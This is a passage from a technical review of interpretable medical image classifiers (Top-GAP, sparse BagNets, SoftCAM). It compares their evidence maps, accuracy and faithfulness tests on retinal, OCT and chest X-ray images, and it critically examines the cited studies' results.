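In the table, accuracy falls slightly, by 3 points, as k decreases from 1,024 to 128, although the paper concludes that Top-GAP can shrink the map while accuracy stays the same. At 69% accuracy, the weak penalty alone gives a smaller map than Top-GAP. Top-GAP does better when the map has to be much smaller. With k = 256, its map is half the size of the strong penalty's, and its accuracy is 4 points higher.

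The penalty alone may be enough to keep a corner cell's sensitivity to the input pixels low. Nieradzik et al. measured this sensitivity, expecting low values because most objects are near the centre. On CUB, it was 0.005 for Top-GAP and 0.002 for the strong penalty alone.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the feature pyramid. The paper doesn't test the pyramid with plain average pooling, or with top-k pooling but no penalty. The ablations also don't report IoU or accuracy on Waterbirds, so it's unclear which component produced those gains.

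Another study suggests that the components interact. In *Beyond Global Average Pooling*, Körschens, Bodesheim and Denzler (2022) trained ResNet-50 with and without a pyramid and scored how well boxes drawn from its maps matched the annotated birds in CUB. With average pooling, a 28 × 28 pyramid raised the score from 62.2 to 63.9. A 56 × 56 pyramid, the size that Top-GAP uses, scored only 59.4 with average pooling but 63.0 with max pooling. Without a pyramid, max pooling scored lower than average pooling. On OpenImages, where objects are larger, adding the pyramid to average pooling made localization worse. The pyramid could therefore explain part of Top-GAP's improvement on birds, although a finer grid doesn't always improve the map.

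Liu and colleagues found the same with mammograms. They used Dice, an overlap measure similar to IoU, to compare maps from three depths of one network. For malignant lesions, the middle map, with 92 × 60 cells, scored 0.319. The coarsest map scored 0.213 and the finest scored 0.155.

### Choosing k without knowing the object's size

Top-GAP works best when the objects are all about the same size and that size is known. Nieradzik et al. call this knowledge a size prior. It is realistic to have one for a microscope with fixed magnification, but not for photographs, where a boat's size depends on its distance. A boat measuring 32 × 32 pixels covers 64 cells of the map, while one that fills half the picture covers 1,568. If k is 64, at most a small part of the large boat can count toward the average. If k is 1,568, the small boat's cells make up only 4% of the average, so training encourages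 the network to use the water as evidence too.

When the size is unknown or varies, Nieradzik et al. suggest choosing the k that gives the highest accuracy. Shen and colleagues' results show why accuracy is a weak guide. They trained five networks for each pooling rule, with the other settings fixed. The table gives the average Dice overlap with the lesions and the AUC, which is the probability that the network ranks a random breast with cancer above a random one without it.

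| Pooling | AUC, malignant | Dice, malignant | Dice, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.890 | 0.127 | 0.103 |
| Top 1% | 0.906 | 0.190 | 0.147 |
| Top 3% | 0.913 | 0.228 | 0.178 |
| Top 10% | 0.914 | 0.156 | 0.182 |
| Top 20% | 0.907 | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Average | 0.903 | 0.065 | 0.181 |

The AUC is practically the same for top 3% and top 10%, so classification alone gives no reason to prefer either, but the overlap with malignant lesions is almost a third lower at 10%. The best setting also depends on the class. For benign lesions, average pooling overlaps about as well as top 3%, while for malignant ones it is by far the worst.

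In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the map highlighted only part of a large malignant lesion. They blamed the fixed percentage, which can't suit lesions of every size, and proposed learning the percentage from each image. A year later, Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, still used a fixed percentage.

*Adaptive Patch Contrast for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2024) selects k automatically, but it aims to outline objects, so it doesn't test whether the selected regions better explain a classifier's decision. There seems to be no published version of Top-GAP that adapts k to the image.

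Karjauv warns that top-k pooling is not a drop-in replacement for average pooling, because changing the pooling also changes what the network learns. Karjauv suggests giving background cells a separate, learned role in the pooling, so that they no longer have to support one of the object classes. The number of cells used for a decision could then vary with the object, but nobody has yet worked out how to learn such a role from image labels alone.

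## Sparse BagNets: a penalty on evidence maps for eye disease

Top-GAP works best when the object's size is known. In diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina, the evidence in a photograph of the eye may be one tiny red dot or many lesions of several kinds, so no single k suits every image. Researchers studying this disease have instead put a penalty on the heatmap, so that the model learns how much of it to keep.

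The lesions include microaneurysms (the small red dots), haemorrhages and bright patches called exudates. Doctors grade the disease as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative). Grade 2 or higher is called referable, because the patient should see an ophthalmologist.

### A first attempt with gradients

*Deep Image Mining for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Quellec, Charrière and colleagues, 2016) describes an early attempt to train a retinal network to produce sparse heatmaps. The heatmap shows how much the network's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker without changing hue. Each pixel's heatmap value is calculated by multiplying each of its colour values by the corresponding gradient, adding the products and taking the absolute value. HiResCAM similarly multiplies feature-map values by their gradients.

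These heatmaps also highlighted healthy blood vessels near lesions. Pooling layers merge neighbouring pixels, so a vessel beside a lesion shares some of the large gradients that the lesion produces. Quellec and colleagues added an L1 penalty on the heatmap to the training loss, hoping the network would learn filters that distinguish vessels from lesions. Because the heatmap consists of gradients, each training step needs an extra pass through the network to compute second derivatives.

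The researchers trained the network to detect referable disease, then checked its heatmaps against lesions that four experts had outlined in 89 photographs. The table shows the effect of the penalty's weight. AUC here measures how well the network ranks referable images above non-referable ones. The lesion score is the average share of lesions found as the number of false alarms allowed per image rises from zero to ten.

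| Penalty weight | AUC | Lesion score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.948 | 0.499 |
| 0.0001 | 0.948 | 0.543 |
| 0.001 | 0.947 | 0.600 |
| 0.01 | 0.546 | 0.375 |

Penalty weights up to 0.001 improve the heatmaps and barely reduce the classifier's performance. At a weight of 0.01, the classifier is close to guessing. The heatmaps also improved when the researchers chose the settings on 90% of the photographs and tested on the rest. The score rose from 0.412 to 0.500 for small red dots and from 0.523 to 0.614 for haemorrhages. The penalty did not help AlexNet, an older network that received the images at half the resolution and never learned to detect the red dots. Its score for them was 0.032 with or without the penalty.

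The lesion score measures how well a heatmap agrees with annotations, which can differ from how faithfully it describes the network. In the study's two better networks, the score for bright lesions fell during training once they had learned to detect red ones. Quellec and colleagues explain that red lesions are usually enough to detect referable disease. A heatmap that leaves out a bright lesion, such as an exudate, may therefore describe the network correctly.

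### Cells that see only 33 pixels

A CAM divides the score exactly among its cells, which a gradient heatmap of this kind doesn't do for pixels. But in a deep network, each cell of a CAM can depend on the whole image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, addressed this by limiting the receptive field. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace many of the 3 × 3 ones, so that each cell depends only on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear layer scores every patch for every class, and the network averages each class's scores across patches.

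A BagNet with 33-pixel patches ranked the right label among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel patches it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. A BagNet ignores how the patches fit together, so five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. It is also slower than a ResNet-50, processing 155 images per second against 570, because it shrinks its feature maps less.

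The map now locates the evidence to within one patch, but that evidence can still be a spurious cue. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for photographs.

Djoumessi and colleagues adapted the 33-pixel version to retinal photographs in 2023. Their model computes an evidence map for each class in a single pass, whereas the original had to process patches separately to produce a map. Neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart, so a 512-pixel image gives a map of about 60 × 60 cells. A red dot away from the image's edge falls within at least 16 overlapping patches.

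### What the L1 penalty charges for

The dense BagNet, trained without a penalty, produced maps full of positive and negative values, including many on parts of the retina with no clinical relevance. The sparse BagNet adds an L1 penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss. With A_c(i) for the value of class c's map at cell i, the training loss is

L = cross-entropy + λ Σ_c Σᵢ |A_c(i)|

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Djoumessi and colleagues picked the highest value at which performance on validation images "did not drop too strongly". They suggest that a manufacturer could first set a minimum acceptable performance and then use the strongest penalty at which the model still reaches it.

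The penalty applies to the total amount of evidence in the map, not to its area. The three maps below have four cells each and give the same score.

| Map | Score (average) | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 0; 0, 0] | 1 | 4 |
| [1, 1; 1, 1] | 1 | 4 |
| [5, −3; 4, −2] | 1 | 14 |

As with Top-GAP's penalty, concentrating the evidence saves nothing. Only the third map costs more, because its positive and negative values partly cancel.

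Cells still go to zero because some patches are more informative than others. A BagNet gives identical patches identical values, whatever the rest of the image contains. Patches of healthy retina occur in both healthy and diseased eyes, so giving them a nonzero value does little to separate the two groups and adds to the penalty in every image. A patch with a haemorrhage occurs mostly in diseased eyes, so giving it a nonzero value reduces the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

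### Slightly more missed cases, far fewer stray patches

Djoumessi and colleagues used 45,923 photographs from a public Kaggle competition, after removing those of poor quality. The table compares three networks on referable disease. Sensitivity is the share of referable cases that the network detects, and specificity is the share of other images that it correctly classifies as not referable.

| Network | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
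|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.0 | 99.3 | 94.2 | 0.960 |
| Dense BagNet | 77.9 | 99.1 | 93.6 | 0.957 |
| Sparse BagNet | 75.0 | 100 | 92.8 | 0.937 |

Out of 100 referable cases, the ResNet misses 19, the dense BagNet 22 and the sparse BagNet 25, so the smaller patches and the penalty each lead to about three more misses. The sparse BagNet also raises fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold could recover some of the missed cases. It wouldn't recover all the lost performance, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it fell by 0.020 with the penalty, compared with 0.003 for the smaller patches.

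The accuracies in the table are hard to reconcile with the dataset. Only 12% of the images have grade 2 or higher, so the sparse network's sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 97%, not 92.8%. The other two rows have the same problem. The order of the three networks is probably right, but the exact sensitivities are less certain than they appear in the table.

The maps changed much more than the accuracy did. An ophthalmologist marked the lesions on 15 test images, and the researchers calculated the share of patches with a positive score that contained a marked lesion. It was 0.219 for the dense BagNet and 0.791 for the sparse one. When they showed the ophthalmologist the remaining patches again, she decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. However, she knew the network had picked these patches, which may have influenced her.

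Fifteen images is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is hard to interpret, though, because a network can raise this share by marking fewer patches. If an eye has ten lesions and the map marks only the most obvious one, the share is 1. The paper doesn't report how many lesions the maps marked. Counting patches by sign also treats a barely positive patch the same as a strongly positive one, which puts a dense map at a disadvantage.

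In healthy eyes, the share of non-zero values that were negative (evidence against disease) rose from 92.2% to 99.1%. In diseased eyes, the share that were positive (evidence for disease) rose from 14.5% to 37.4%. Most of the sparse map's non-zero values in diseased eyes were therefore still negative, presumably because most of the retina has no lesions.

### A tidier map of the same classifier

The sign of a patch's evidence is also partly arbitrary because, as the first section explained, adding the same map to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such a shift does change the L1 penalty, so the penalty may make the map cleaner partly by shifting it in ways that don't affect the predictions.

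In a network with two classes, only the difference between a cell's two values affects the prediction, and that difference is 4 in every row.

| Value for "healthy" | Value for "diseased" | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −2 | 2 | 4 |
| −4 | 0 | 4 |

The penalty discourages the first version but is the same for the other three, even though the last leaves the "diseased" map blank at this cell.

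The same shift can change the count above of positive patches with and without a lesion. Suppose a patch of healthy retina has the values 1 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "diseased". The patch is evidence for "healthy" overall, but it counts as a positive patch without a lesion. Lowering both values by 0.5 reduces the sum of absolute values from 1.5 to 0.5, and the patch no longer counts as positive. The network's decision stays the same.

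With five grades, the penalty at each cell is smallest when the median class value is subtracted from all five values. Values of (3, 4, 6, 5, 4) become (−1, 0, 2, 1, 0), which reduces the sum of absolute values from 22 to 4. The network can shift its maps only as far as its features and final weights allow, so it may not reach this minimum everywhere.

It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from such shifts. They can't explain all of it, because a pure shift would have left sensitivity and AUC unchanged. The dense network may also have had little shift to remove, since its training included weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that also discourages weights shared by all classes. The paper doesn't report a direct check, which would be to subtract the "healthy" map from the "diseased" one in both networks and count lesions in the patches where the difference is positive.

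### The grade that disappeared

The penalty's effect on the networks' decisions is clearest in the second experiment, where Djoumessi and colleagues trained them to give one of the five grades. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86.4% for the dense BagNet, 85.0% for the sparse one and 86.2% for the ResNet. The table shows the percentage of images of each grade that the two BagNets labelled correctly.

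| True grade | Share of dataset | Dense BagNet | Sparse BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, healthy | 73 | 97 | 98 |
| 1, mild | 15 | 34 | 29 |
| 2, moderate | 8 | 68 | 70 |
| 3, severe | 3 | 52 | 0 |
| 4, proliferative | 1 | 43 | 22 |

The sparse network recognised none of the severe cases, labelling 95% of them moderate and about 5% healthy or mild. It also labelled 70% of all proliferative cases moderate and 8% healthy, missing 78% in total, while the dense network labelled 3% healthy. Most of the patients the sparse network missed would still be referred, since moderate disease warrants a referral, but the grade would understate how serious their condition was.

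This failure barely shows in overall accuracy because severe cases make up only 3% of the images, so missing about half of them lowers accuracy by roughly 1.5 points. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the reference grades beyond chance, fell more visibly, from 0.830 to 0.780. The penalty in this experiment was much weaker than in the first, with λ at 0.000006 instead of 0.00005.

Djoumessi and colleagues think the likely cause is that the architecture wasn't designed for the larger lesions that occur in these grades. But the dense BagNet uses the same 33-pixel patches and recognised 52% of the severe cases, so patch size can't be the whole explanation and the penalty must have played a part.

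Two years later, some of the same researchers offered another explanation. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) again saw that stronger sparsity often made networks miss late stages, and they suspected that the training set contained too few examples. Rarity alone doesn't explain the misses either. If a pattern occurred only in severe cases, the penalty for marking it would apply only in those images, so the penalty would be as rare as the benefit.

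The two explanations work better together. A 33-pixel window on a large haemorrhage may look much like a window on a smaller one in a moderate case. Evidence for "severe" would then also appear in moderate images, which are more than twice as common as severe ones, and in those images it would both add to the penalty and push the network towards the wrong answer. Marking those patches as "moderate" and leaving the "severe" map empty could then give a lower training loss. This is speculative. Training the sparse network on equal numbers of each grade would test whether rarity contributes, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

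If the account is right, the penalty is risky for large lesions because it can remove evidence that is weak in each cell and convincing only when added up over many cells. The lesions' area is not itself the problem, since the penalty is the same whether evidence is spread out or concentrated. A small map then means that the network has stopped using part of the evidence. The map still accurately shows what the network uses, but the network has become worse at grading.

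The 2025 hybrid network is designed to fix this with a self-attention layer before the class maps, which lets each cell use information from other cells in the same window. With the penalty, its kappa on the five grades was 0.809, compared with 0.780 for the sparse BagNet and 0.838 for its own dense version. But a cell's value no longer comes from a single 33-pixel patch, so the map locates the evidence less exactly.

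The best patch size also seems to depend on the disease. A deletion test compared two sparse hybrids, one built on a BagNet and the other on a ResNet with much larger receptive fields. The BagNet version did better on diabetic retinopathy, but the ResNet version did better on age-related macular degeneration, perhaps because that disease has larger lesions. The type of penalty may matter too. *Soft-CAM* (2025) recommends a ridge penalty instead of L1 when the relevant regions are large.

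### Six ophthalmologists with and without the boxes

Another way to judge a map is to test whether it helps the people who use it. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues did this in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (PLOS Digital Health, 2025). They trained a sparse BagNet to detect any retinopathy, including the mild form that even experienced ophthalmologists find difficult. On the Kaggle test images its AUC was 0.904, against 0.935 for a ResNet-50. On ten datasets from other sources, the BagNet had the higher AUC on four and the ResNet on six.

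Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 images. Of the boxes that the researchers drew around the network's highest-scoring patches, 96% contained a marked lesion (97.0% for moderate cases and 78.3% for mild ones). Of the boxes drawn from guided backpropagation on the ResNet, 65.6% did. This comparison is weak support for a claim about faithfulness, because guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. The study didn't include a dense BagNet.

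Six ophthalmologists, with a median of nine years' experience, then completed three tasks in which they judged whether photographs showed retinopathy. Each task used 60 images (20 healthy, 20 mild and 20 moderate), chosen so that the network was right on exactly 75% of them. In the first task, the ophthalmologists worked without the network's help. In the second, they saw its prediction and confidence, and in the third, they also saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the strongest evidence.

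| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images (%) | 61.1 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Accuracy, healthy (%) | 56.7 | 84.2 | 81.7 |
| Accuracy, mild (%) | 48.3 | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Seconds per image | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

The prediction raised accuracy by 14.7 points, and the boxes added another 2.8, which could easily be chance. For mild cases the boxes added 11.6 points, and the improvement over working alone was statistically significant only with the boxes. But the difference between having the boxes and having only the prediction was not significant, so the study doesn't establish that the boxes made readers more accurate.

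The evidence on speed is stronger. Readers took 26% less time with the boxes than with the prediction alone, probably because they knew where to look first. Practice might also have made them faster, since the paper doesn't mention varying the order of the tasks. But they didn't speed up between the first task and the second, so practice probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant change in the readers' accuracy on images the network misclassified, and they conclude that its errors did no harm. But the study had only 15 such images per task and six readers, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Three of the readers also co-wrote the paper. The analysis treated all 360 judgements per task as independent, although each reader made 60 of them, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

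The study doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because it compares tasks with boxes to tasks without them, and every box came from the sparse network. The limit of 12 boxes also removes some of the clutter, and the researchers could have applied the same limit to a dense map by drawing its 12 strongest patches. To test whether the penalty itself helps doctors, they would have needed a fourth task with boxes from the dense BagNet.

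## SoftCAM: lasso and ridge penalties on ordinary networks

A BagNet is a special design, and its small patches make it somewhat less accurate. In *SoftCAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) apply the sparse BagNet's method to two ordinary networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and add a ridge penalty for diseases that affect large areas. They posted the paper in 2025, and it appeared at the conference Medical Imaging with Deep Learning in July 2026.

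### What changes in each network

SoftCAM replaces the final fully connected layer of ResNet-50 with a 1 × 1 convolution and moves the averaging step after it. The convolution applies the same weights to every cell separately, which gives one evidence map per class. The network then averages each map to get that class's score.

In a ResNet, this only reorders the computation, so without a penalty the evidence map is the ordinary CAM. *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2018) had already proved that localization maps can be taken directly from a network's feature maps.

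In *TTE-CAM*, a short paper at the same conference, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) made the swap without retraining by copying the final weights of trained ResNet-50s into 1 × 1 convolutions. Accuracy stayed at 89.9% for diabetic retinopathy and 95.3% for pneumonia, and the maps were identical to CAMs. The new layer makes it convenient to penalise the map during training, but one could also compute a standard ResNet's CAM at each training step and penalise that.

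VGG-16 needs larger changes. Its first fully connected layer takes 512 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells and has a separate weight for each of the 25,088 values. A 1 × 1 convolution applies the same weights to the 512 values in each cell, so it can't reuse the old weights. TTE-CAM excludes VGG for this reason, and SoftCAM has to train the new layers.

In return, the converted VGG's score is exactly the average of its evidence map. Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to give an exact map on a standard VGG-16.

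For an image 512 pixels wide, both networks produce maps of 16 × 16 cells, compared with about 60 × 60 for the sparse BagNet. Their receptive fields are also many times wider than the BagNet's 33 pixels, so their maps are much less informative about which pixels mattered.

### Lasso and ridge

With A_c(i) for the value of class c's map at cell i, the training loss is

L = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ_c Σᵢ |A_c(i)| + λ₂ Σ_c Σᵢ A_c(i)²

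The first penalty is the lasso (L1), which the sparse BagNet also uses, and the second is the ridge (L2). Using both is called an elastic net. Djoumessi and Berens mostly tested the penalties separately and compared them with a version that has neither.

Suppose that training without a penalty would give a cell on a lesion the value 1 and a neighbouring cell the value 0.2. Suppose also that the classification loss grows by half the squared distance from these values. The table shows each cell's final value when the penalty's weight is 0.3.

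| Penalty | Cell on the lesion | Neighbouring cell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 |
| Lasso | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ridge | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The lasso subtracts the same amount from both cells and stops at zero, so the weaker cell disappears. The ridge divides both by 1.6, which keeps the pattern but makes it fainter.

The ridge penalty also separates cases that the lasso penalty treats as equal. In the earlier two-class example, the lasso penalty was 4 whether a cell's values for "healthy" and "diseased" were 0 and 4, −2 and 2, or −4 and 0. The ridge penalties are 16, 8 and 16, so the ridge favours −2 and 2, and the "diseased" map can't go blank at that cell merely because both values have shifted.

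### Accuracy with and without the penalty

Djoumessi and Berens used three kinds of image: the Kaggle photographs of the retina (fundus photographs), chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. In the two-class tasks, the networks separated healthy eyes from eyes with any retinopathy, and normal OCT scans from scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina.

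Accuracy stayed close to that of the original networks on all three kinds of image, with and without the lasso, and sometimes rose slightly. With the ridge penalty, both networks reached 95% on the X-rays, about the same as the unpenalised ResNet-50 in TTE-CAM. SoftCAM used the strongest lasso that did not significantly reduce performance on validation images, so a large loss would have been surprising. The chosen strength varied widely. On the fundus photographs, λ₁ was 0.00005 for ResNet and 0.000001 for VGG.

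When ResNet classified all five grades of retinopathy, its Cohen's kappa rose slightly. The sparse BagNet's kappa had fallen when it stopped recognising severe cases, so ResNet seems less likely to have failed in the same way, though only the results for each grade could rule this out.

### Do the maps fall on the lesions?

To measure precision, Djoumessi and Berens enlarged each map to the image's size and divided it into patches of 33 × 33 pixels. They took up to 30 patches with the highest positive averages and counted how many overlapped a lesion or box that clinicians had marked. The table shows the percentage that overlapped for the two SoftCAM versions and three post-hoc methods. One of these, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients at each pixel as a blank image gradually turns into the real one.

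| Map | Fundus, ResNet | Fundus, VGG | OCT, ResNet | OCT, VGG | X-ray, ResNet | X-ray, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 37 | 65 | 14 | 14 | 67 | 61 |
| Guided backpropagation | 30 | 43 | 23 | 23 | 55 | 58 |
| Integrated gradients | 28 | 33 | 20 | 20 | 52 | 55 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 39 | 54 | 46 | 72 | 65 | 64 |
| SoftCAM, lasso | 52 | 65 | 86 | 82 | 73 | 63 |

The lasso version has the highest precision in four of the six columns and ties with Grad-CAM for VGG on fundus photographs. For VGG on X-rays, LayerCAM is slightly more precise, at 65%.

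On a ResNet, Grad-CAM and unpenalised SoftCAM should give nearly the same map, and their precision is similar on fundus photographs and X-rays. On OCT scans, however, precision is 14% for Grad-CAM and 46% for SoftCAM. The formulas don't explain this gap, so it must come from differences between the two trained networks, from the software or from an error in the table.

An error is plausible, because when Djoumessi and Berens counted only the top 15 patches, all five post-hoc methods had the same OCT precision on ResNet as on VGG, to two decimal places. These networks are very different, and on fundus photographs Grad-CAM's precision was 37% for one and 65% for the other. The software can also affect precision. In TTE-CAM, Grad-CAM had a precision of 39% and CAM 33% on the same ResNet, although the two maps should match apart from how the software cuts and rescales them.

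Comparing SoftCAM with and without the lasso avoids most of these problems. The penalty raised precision by 13 and 11 points on fundus photographs and by 40 and 10 points on OCT scans. On X-rays, it raised precision by 8 points with ResNet and lowered it by 1 point with VGG. Part of the gain may come from marking fewer patches, as with the sparse BagNet. Djoumessi and Berens observed that the regions in the lasso maps were mostly a subset of those in the unpenalised maps.

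### The deletion test goes both ways

The deletion test blanks out the top 30 patches one after another and records the network's confidence relative to its starting value. It uses only images that the original network and both SoftCAM versions classified correctly. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Map | Fundus, ResNet | Fundus, VGG | OCT, ResNet | OCT, VGG | X-ray, ResNet | X-ray, VGG |
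|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| SoftCAM, lasso | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

SoftCAM scores best on the X-rays and, with ResNet, on the OCT scans. Guided backpropagation scores best on the fundus photographs with both networks and on the OCT scans with VGG. On the fundus photographs with ResNet, the two versions of SoftCAM had the worst scores of the seven methods tested, although Djoumessi and Berens describe SoftCAM as slightly below the best post-hoc methods on these photographs. Score-CAM and LayerCAM, which are not in the table, scored 0.67 and 0.65.

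Guided backpropagation does surprisingly well for a method that failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. It works on individual pixels, so it can pick out a small red dot that a 16 × 16 map blurs into its surroundings. It also tends to trace edges regardless of what the network has learned, and many of the sharp edges in a retinal photograph may belong to lesions.

The order changes again when there are more classes. On the five retinopathy grades with ResNet, the lasso version scored 0.856 and the unpenalised one 0.870, both better than guided backpropagation at 0.899. With VGG, LayerCAM did best at 0.869, the lasso version scored 0.882, and the unpenalised version tied for last at 0.905. On four classes of OCT scan, the lasso version did best with both networks, but the unpenalised one was the worst of the seven with ResNet. The doctoral thesis *Self-Explainable Machine Learning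 for Medical Image Analysis* (Djoumessi, 2026), which presents SoftCAM as a generalisation of the sparse BagNet, concludes that SoftCAM consistently gave more precise and faithful explanations. These results support that conclusion for precision in most cases, but not for faithfulness.

### When the best-placed map is not the most faithful

Djoumessi and Berens noticed that precision and the deletion test could rank maps differently. On the X-rays with ResNet, they report that the unpenalised version was the most precise and the lasso version had the best deletion score. Their table for 30 patches shows the reverse, with 65% precision and a deletion score of 0.92 for the unpenalised version, and 73% and 0.93 for the lasso version, so it isn't clear which version won on which measure. The difference between the two measures is clearer on the fundus photographs. With ResNet, the lasso version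 had the highest precision, at 52%, but the second-worst deletion score, while guided backpropagation had the best deletion score but a precision of 30%.

They take this as a reason to develop measures that balance agreement with clinicians against fidelity to the model. However, such a measure could give the same middling score to a faithful map that falls outside the lesions and an unfaithful one that covers them, although the first indicates a problem with the network and the second a problem with the map.

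### Comparing maps from different networks

In these tables, the post-hoc maps describe the original networks, while the SoftCAM maps describe separately trained networks. A better deletion score could therefore come from a better map or from the difference between the networks.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) argues that the usual deletion test, which removes patch after patch, can't compare models because the result depends on how confident each model is. Suppose a network's score for "pneumonia" is 4 higher than its score for "healthy", and removing the top patch halves the gap. Its confidence falls from 98.2% to 88.1%, which is 90% of the starting value. A second network has the same scores divided by two. It makes the same decisions and ranks the patches in the same order, but its confidence falls from 88.1% to 73.1%, which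 is 83% of the starting value. The second network gets a better deletion score even though its map is equally accurate.

Both of SoftCAM's penalties shrink the values in the map, and the class scores are averages of those values, so a penalised network could do better on the deletion test partly because it is less confident. A similar problem occurs outside vision. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) found that deleting letters from a DNA sequence also changed how one of two models divided up its input, so the test measured different things in the two models.

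With ResNet, Grad-CAM on the original network and SoftCAM without a penalty are in effect the same method applied to two training runs of the same model, yet their deletion scores differ by 0.05 on fundus photographs, 0.12 on OCT scans and 0.03 on X-rays. Apart from any differences in the software, these gaps must come from retraining, so they give a rough idea of how much scores vary between trained networks. In the two-class tasks, the lasso changed SoftCAM's score by 0.04 or less in five of the six columns, improving it in three and worsening it in two. Only the improvement on OCT scans with ResNet, from 0.61 to 0.31, is clearly larger than the gaps from retraining. It also appears with four classes, where the score fell from 0.825 to 0.609, so it is probably not due to chance in one training run. Part of it could still come from a change in confidence.

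A comparison is fairer when every method is applied to the same network. Djoumessi and Berens did this in TTE-CAM, but only without a penalty. They masked the ten highest-ranked regions and measured the effect on the predicted probability, where lower scores are again better. On fundus photographs, the built-in map scored 0.629, the same as CAM and Grad-CAM, and integrated gradients did slightly better at 0.605. On the X-rays, the built-in map scored 0.953 and integrated gradients 0.963. They say that better localization is not the contribution of TTE-CAM. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind on a network trained with the lasso or ridge penalty.

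Hesse and colleagues designed a test that does allow comparisons between models. They first fine-tune each network on images, half of which have one random patch blanked out, so that images with a missing patch resemble its training data. Then they remove one patch at a time and measure how far the class score falls. The result is the rank correlation between these drops and the map's total in each patch. Halving all of a network's scores can't affect the result because it doesn't change the ranks.

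On ImageNet, a BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached a correlation of 0.797. The best general-purpose method on a ResNet-50, a form of integrated gradients, reached 0.25, and Grad-CAM was also far below the BagNet. Since Grad-CAM is exact for the cells of a ResNet-50, building the same map into the prediction is unlikely to raise its correlation much. The BagNet's advantage probably comes from its small receptive fields, which SoftCAM gives up to use ordinary networks. But the BagNet was less accurate, with 68.4% after fine-tuning compared with 76.9% for the ResNet-50.

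### Precision against coverage on pneumonia

Pneumonia can spread over large parts of the lungs, and the X-rays come with boxes around the affected areas. Djoumessi and Berens measured activation precision, which is the share of the map's positive values that lies inside the boxes. They also measured coverage using activation sensitivity, which is the sum of the positive values inside the boxes divided by the area of the boxes.

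The lasso version had the highest precision and the ridge version the highest coverage. SoftCAM without a penalty was consistently between them. All three generally did better than the post-hoc methods on both measures.

For example, suppose an image has six cells and the box contains the first four. The two maps below give the same class score because their values have the same sum. Coverage is computed after dividing each map by its largest value.

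| Map (box, then outside) | Lasso cost | Ridge cost | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 0, 0, 0], [0, 0] | 4 | 16 | 100% | 25% |
| [1, 1, 1, 0.5], [0.5, 0] | 4 | 3.5 | 88% | 88% |

The lasso penalty is the same for both maps, but it removes weak cells. On real X-rays, these cells may often lie outside the boxes, which would explain the higher precision. The ridge penalty is much smaller for the second map, so training with it pushes the network to spread its evidence over many cells. This directly raises coverage, because a map with similar values everywhere stays bright after rescaling, unlike a map with one strong peak.

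The better penalty therefore depends on the disease and on how harmful it would be to miss part of it. A reader looking for a few red dots in a retina needs a precise map, while a map that marks only one corner of an infected lung could lead a doctor to underestimate the infection. Djoumessi and Berens suggest combining the two penalties to suit the task. Like choosing k in Top-GAP, this requires a rough idea of how large the relevant regions are.

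Wide coverage also doesn't prove that the network used the whole area. On 512-pixel X-rays, a cell near the middle of ResNet-50's map can draw on almost the entire image, so many cells inside a box could get their positive values from the same small part of the lung. The ridge penalty would encourage this duplication. Blanking out different parts of a box in turn would test for it. If only one part affects the score, the broad highlight is misleading about which pixels the network used, even though every cell in it contributed to the prediction.

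## Learned masks and patch weights: AIM and SAP-ViT

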